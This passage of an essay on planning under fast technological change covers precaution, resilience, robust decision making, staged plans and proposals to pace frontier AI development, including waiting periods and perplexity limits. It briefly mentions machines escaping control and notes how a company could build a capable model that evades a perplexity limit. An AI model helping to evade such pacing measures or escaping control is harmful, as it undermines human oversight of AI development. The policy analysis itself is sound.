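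So far the evidence fits the first problem better. AI's progress in research has been closer to what MacAskill and Moorhouse expected, including their prediction that it would be fastest in subjects like mathematics. The coding study and the little-used tutor at the University of Maryland fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of what happens afterwards. Their doubt that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted computers looks weaker than in 2025, though a count of working hours could still support it.

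Some effects, however, occur before institutions change. Young mathematicians began to reconsider their careers before universities had cut many posts, because they could see what the models could do. Software flaws pose a greater danger, because one attacker with a capable model can use a new flaw on the day the model finds it, while the defence works only after thousands of organisations have installed the repair. Slow adoption gives assessors time to study harms that come from widespread use, but it prolongs the danger when one user can do the harm and everyone else has to adopt the remedy.

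## How to plan when forecasts fail

A government has to approve a technology, ban it, build for it or wait, even if the report it asked for is unfinished because the assessors ran out of time. Bostrom objected that if nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody has a reason to steer towards a good outcome. Advice on planning is therefore mostly about the years before a singularity, when forecasts are poor but not worthless.

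### Day-to-day judgment

Von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued in a 1955 essay in Fortune that faster machines had not much shortened how long things took, because people's habits and reaction times set most time scales. People had instead used the extra speed to do larger things over a wider area, so he thought they were running out of room.

John von Neumann rejected bans on dangerous technologies. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. Anyone who learned to improve the climate, for example, would also have learned to use it as a weapon. Governments that tried to keep secret military science apart from open science succeeded for perhaps five years. A ban would also have to hold everywhere, because a forbidden technique could give a country a military advantage. The existence of an authority strong enough to enforce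 such a ban would be a sign that the world had already solved its international problems.

Von Neumann thought that what remained was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He considered it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance, and named only the qualities people would need: patience, flexibility and intelligence.

John von Neumann's own forecasts in "Can We Survive Technology?" (1955) support the case for flexible planning. He expected that within a few decades energy might be free and people would probably be intervening in the climate. A government that had staked its budget on either forecast would have wasted the money, whereas one that reviewed its decisions each year could have stopped spending.

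But day-to-day judgment handles one of the essay's cases, global warming, badly. Von Neumann noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. A government that approved one more coal power station each year could have had good reasons every time, because a single station has a tiny effect and most of the warming comes later. People can correct earlier small decisions with later ones only if the bad results appear soon and can be undone, and CFCs, for example, showed no sign of harm for 46 years.

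Von Neumann asked whether people could adjust quickly enough. His most hopeful answer was that the species had come through similar tests before. This is weak reassurance, because any species able to ask the question must have survived its earlier tests.

His case against bans has also lost some force, because governments later phased out CFCs almost everywhere without a world government. The phase-out was easier because manufacturers could make substitutes and CFCs gave no army an advantage, so his argument may still hold for technologies that do give a military advantage.

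### Giving weight to the worse forecast

Jonas thought that people's power had outgrown their foresight. In his 1972 essay, he concluded that ignorance of a technology's final consequences is itself a reason for restraint, which is the next best thing to wisdom. Several years later, he turned this into a rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, under the heading "Prevalence of the Bad over the Good Prognosis". The rule was that when forecasts of a technology's distant effects disagree and the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to the worse forecast.

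Jonas accepts that people may gamble with their own savings and that every decision puts other people's interests at some risk. But he argues that nobody may stake humanity's existence on a better life for those now living, because future people can't agree to the bet and extinction can't be reversed. A risk-benefit analyst might accept a 1% chance of extinction in exchange for a 99% chance of enough wealth, but Jonas would refuse however great the wealth.

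Hans Jonas also had a political reason for giving more weight to the worse forecast. Elected governments answer to people who are alive, and "the non-existent has no lobby". Fear makes people careful about dangers that may soon affect them, but he thought it would not do so for distant dangers, which mostly look harmless when they begin.

Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* quotes Jonas's defence of people who warn of disaster. He argues that a prophecy of doom is "made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists when things turn out well. This defence is fair to the people who warned about the ozone layer, but anyone whose warning was simply wrong can also use it.

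The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more damaging criticism of precautionary rules in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Doing nothing also has a worst case, so a rule based on the worst case can forbid every option. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations. Someone who feared a meltdown most could have cited Jonas in support of that decision, but so could someone who feared global warming more and wanted to close coal stations first.

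The difficulty remains even if the rule is limited to threats against humanity as a whole. Some people most fear machines that escape control, while others most fear an authoritarian state that builds such machines first. To choose between these fears, a planner has to judge how likely each outcome is, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Choices that are cheap to correct

People mostly learn what a technology does after it has become entrenched and hard to change, so Collingridge advised them to prefer choices that are easy to correct. A good choice lets people discover a mistake quickly, fix it at low cost before it does much damage, and still have other options open.

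Suppose, using invented numbers, that an electricity company expects to need 1,000 extra megawatts. It can build one large power station for $1,000 million, or add up to ten small ones as demand grows, at $120 million each. If all the demand appears, the small stations cost $200 million more. If only half appears, the company stops after five and has spent $600 million, while the large station would still have cost $1,000 million. On average, the small stations are cheaper if the chance that only half the demand appears is above one in three. The company only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold, which is much easier than forecasting demand.

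A planner who buys only small things that are easy to correct individually may still end up with a system that nobody can correct. Cars, for example, don't have to be built in large, expensive blocks like nuclear power stations, and a household can sell its car in a day. Yet cars became one of the most entrenched technologies because so many roads, suburbs and shops depend on them.

Some benefits require commitment. A manufacturer won't build a factory beside a railway that the government might remove next year. Keeping the option to remove the railway therefore makes it less useful, because other people have a reason not to rely on it.

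### Recovering instead of predicting

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting particular harms and preventing them. Resilience means being able to cope with harms after they appear and learn from them. He thought governments relied too much on anticipation, spending money on dangers that never arrive and leaving less for the ones that do.

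A health ministry with $100 million, for example, could stockpile drugs against ten possible epidemics at $10 million each, or spend the money on laboratories, spare beds and nurses who can work on any ward. If one of the ten comes, the stockpile is probably better. If a different epidemic comes, the drugs may be useless, but the nurses can still help. The case for resilience therefore gets stronger as the share of unforeseen dangers rises.

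Wildavsky also argued that people become safer partly by taking risks. Joggers are more likely to have a heart attack during a run than at rest, but regular running lowers their overall risk. A regulator who forbids every trial until somebody has proved it safe also prevents discoveries that would have made people safer. Wildavsky still favoured anticipation where people understand a danger well and know how to prevent it.

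Resilience depends on someone surviving to recover. Society learned from asbestos, but the workers who died of it could not recover, and the harm fell on them rather than on the firms that gained from the delay. Society could not learn by trial and error from a disaster that killed everyone. Even smaller shocks can overwhelm a resilient institution if the next one arrives before it has recovered from the last.

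It seems sensible to follow Wildavsky on phone apps and Jonas on engineered viruses, but it is hard to know in advance which kind of technology one is dealing with. In 1930 CFCs would have looked like a case for Wildavsky, since they were replacing gases known to poison people and it was obvious how to stop using them.

### Testing a plan against many futures

The RAND book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, 2003) sets out a method now known as robust decision making. Planners usually forecast first and then choose the best plan for that forecast. In robust decision making, they start with possible plans and search for the futures in which each would fail.

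A city's electricity company might have to decide how much to strengthen its cables for electric cars. First, the people involved list what they can't control (such as how quickly drivers switch and when they charge), the plans they could adopt, and the results they care about, such as cost and power cuts. Analysts then build a computer model that connects the three.

Next, the analysts run each plan through thousands of possible futures, each a different combination of uncertain factors that nobody can control. Five factors with ten possible values each give 100,000 futures. The analysts don't yet say how likely each future is. For each one, they calculate the plan's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.

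They then pick a plan with low regret across most futures and look at what its failures have in common. Perhaps it fails mainly when more than 30% of cars are electric within eight years and most drivers plug in at six in the evening. The company can improve the plan, say by selling cheaper electricity at night, and run the analysis again. The managers don't have to discuss probability until the end, when they only need to judge whether that combination is likely enough to be worth paying to guard against.

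In their main example, on economic growth and pollution, Lempert, Popper and Bankes found that no fixed rate of clean-up did well enough across the range of futures. A flexible strategy did better, setting a near-term pollution target but relaxing it if it proved too expensive to meet.

The method's weak point is the model. All 100,000 futures use the same five quantities, connected in the same way, so if a sixth matters, none of the runs will include it.

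### Planning in stages

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) draws on Dutch water management to describe another method, which covers in more detail how a plan should change over time. For each possible action, planners work out the conditions in which it would stop being good enough. The electricity company's present cables might cope until 20% of cars are electric. Cheaper electricity at night might raise that limit to 35%, and new cables would be enough for any share.

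The planners estimate when each of these limits would be reached, a date that differs between possible futures. They then map which actions can follow which, and choose a first action partly for the later actions it leaves open. Finally, they choose an indicator to watch and the trigger value at which work on the next action has to begin.

London's flood defences follow a plan of this kind, Thames Estuary 2100, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012. The agency is repairing and raising the existing walls first, and delaying the choice of a long-term successor to the Thames Barrier until it knows more about sea level rise. When it updated the plan in 2023, it moved the deadline for raising walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. That still left time to do the work, because the sea rises slowly compared with how fast walls can be built.

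### A choice between three plans

A small table shows why a staged plan can be a good choice even for someone who has no idea which future is coming. The electricity company considers two futures, a slow switch to electric cars and a fast one. It could replace cables only as they wear out, which suits a slow switch, or rebuild the whole network at once, which suits a fast one. Under the staged plan, it would lay wide, empty pipes under the streets now and pull new cables through them if sales of electric cars rise sharply. The payoffs are invented and run from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

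| Plan | Payoff if slow | Payoff if fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for slow change | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Built for fast change | 3 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Staged | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The staged plan's largest regret is only 2, compared with 9 and 7 for the other plans, although it isn't the best plan in either future. In the slow future, the company lays pipes before it needs them, and in the fast one it has to dig again in a few places.

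The staged plan also does well on average. If the chance of the fast future is p, the expected payoffs are 10 − 10p for the slow plan, 3 + 6p for the fast plan and 8 − p for the staged plan. The staged plan beats the slow plan when p is above 2/9, or about 0.22, and the fast plan when p is below 5/7, or about 0.71. An engineer who puts the chance of fast change at 30% and an economist who puts it at 65% can therefore both choose the staged plan without settling their disagreement.

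Forecasts matter again outside that range. If the company had good reason to think fast change was only 10% likely, the slow plan would have a higher expected payoff (9) than the staged plan (7.9). With the table, the company needs only a rough forecast of how likely fast change is.

### Futures that are missing from the table

Both futures in the table are about how fast drivers switch. Neither includes a hacker who breaks into the company's network and turns on every charger in the city at once. If nobody thought of this, the payoffs don't reflect it, and the staged plan's low regret is no evidence that it would cope. The older advice from Wildavsky and Collingridge, to keep spare capacity and make corrections cheap, may still help with a future that nobody wrote down.

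A missing plan can also distort the comparison. Suppose an adviser adds a gamble on an untested kind of cable, which would pay 20 in the fast future and lose 5 in the slow one. This raises the best possible payoff in the fast future to 20 and every other plan's regret there by 11. The largest regrets become 20 for the slow plan, 11 for the fast plan, 13 for the staged plan and 15 for the gamble. The fast plan now has the smallest maximum regret, although nobody chose the gamble and the payoffs of the original three plans haven't changed. Comparing expected payoffs avoids this problem but requires a probability for each future.

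The most serious omission for a world of accelerating change is that the company may not reach the next stage in time. The staged plan's payoff of 7 in the table assumes that the company notices the fast future and installs the cables in time. If it is too late and the plan pays only 1, the plan's largest regret rises to 8, worse than the fast plan's 7. The staged plan also no longer has the best expected payoff at any probability, since it beats the slow plan only when p is above 0.67 and the fast plan only when p is below 0.38.

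If the company has an even chance of finishing in time, the staged plan's average payoff in the fast future is 4, and the plan has the best expected payoff only when p is between one third and one half. If the chance of finishing in time is below about 26%, the staged plan is never the best, whatever the value of p. So a planner who hopes to avoid forecasting the technology still has to forecast how fast his own organisation will move.

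When change is faster, planners have to start earlier and act on weaker evidence. Suppose a power company's cables can cope until 20% of cars are electric, and new ones take three years to install. If the share of electric cars doubles every three years, the company can wait until it reaches 10%. If the share doubles every year, work has to begin at 2.5%, and a company that waited for 5% would have two years to do three years' work. But many products reach 2.5% of a market and get no further, so some of the cables laid this early will turn out to be unnecessary.

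### Choosing what to watch

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan for advanced AI in stages. They want officials to use forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as military planners prepare for a war they may think unlikely, and to decide beforehand which observable events would make them reconsider.

Officials should revise plans that assume a long wait for AGI if certain triggers occur, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks without help, or the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. The right evidence depends on the decision. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI systems can do and whether this changes an existing risk, for example by shifting the balance between computer attackers and defenders. Programmes for workers can wait for changes in jobs and productivity. Investment in innovation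 should continue regardless of the forecasts.

The second trigger shows how hard it is to write a good one. OpenAI's figure of 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, so it does not mean that AI does nearly half of all research. The choice of unit matters even more. By the figures in the GitHub study, AI was responsible for about 94% of the lines of code from developers who used all three generations of tools, but only 23% of their releases. Whether an official would have acted by now therefore depends on which of the two the trigger counts.

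The companies also hold most of the data. Sarma and colleagues think the companies are best placed to track how much of their research AI does, but expect each to hesitate to share its figures while its rivals keep theirs secret. They suggest common standards, either voluntary or arranged by governments. Annual reviews would be too slow if very capable systems arrived in the late 2020s, so officials would need to follow several signs continuously.

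Planners can tie a trigger to a commitment as well as to a review. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think such a limit would help, though less than other ways of slowing AI development (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

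They point out that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would be high enough to seem safe. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and leaves out progress made after the first stage of training. A measure that is reliable when nobody has a reason to manipulate it may become unreliable once a company's plans depend on it.

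### Slowing the technology down

If change happens too fast for a staged plan to keep up, people can also try to slow the change. In 2023, Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and others signed a letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did not sign. By September 2026, he believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if people used that time to make the models safer (essay quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*).

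In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company wants to improve its security and the model's alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

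Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every company at the frontier to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what each measure would achieve.

| Measure | Median estimated delay |
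|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks later | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before each new model helps with AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. It is probably so much shorter than six weeks because research continues in the meantime, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and so slows the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress. All the estimates come from the project's own model of an intelligence explosion,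 and the ranges around the medians are wide.

A delay of two or three days barely slows the technology, but Anthropic also wanted time to prepare. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. If that work succeeds, the next model could arrive nearly on schedule and still be better protected. The delay should be judged by how much of this work the company finishes.

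Outsiders will find that hard to judge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that only Anthropic knows when training was due to begin and when it actually begins, and only Anthropic decides whether the safety work is good enough. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a run by more than a month. The 14-day rule exempts whatever the company counts as safety research. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes a more basic complaint, that Amodei promises to stop if AI can't be built safely but doesn't explain how he would find out.

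Von Neumann would have objected that a country that holds back alone gives its rivals an advantage. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers get much of their speed from following American ones, by learning from American models' outputs and copying methods that others have already shown to work. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to follow and would probably slow down somewhat too.

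This answers the objection to a delay of months better than the objection to a long delay. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead in those estimates, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Such an agreement would need the kind of worldwide enforcement that von Neumann thought impossible, though inspectors might find it easier to watch large computing centres than every laboratory.

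It also matters which stage people slow down. A company that delays training a model has more time to work on testing it and protecting it from theft, but assessors need slower adoption to study the effects of widespread use. If a school system gives an AI tutor to a few hundred classes in the first year and a few thousand in the second, teachers can find out how it affects their pupils while most schools can still turn it down.
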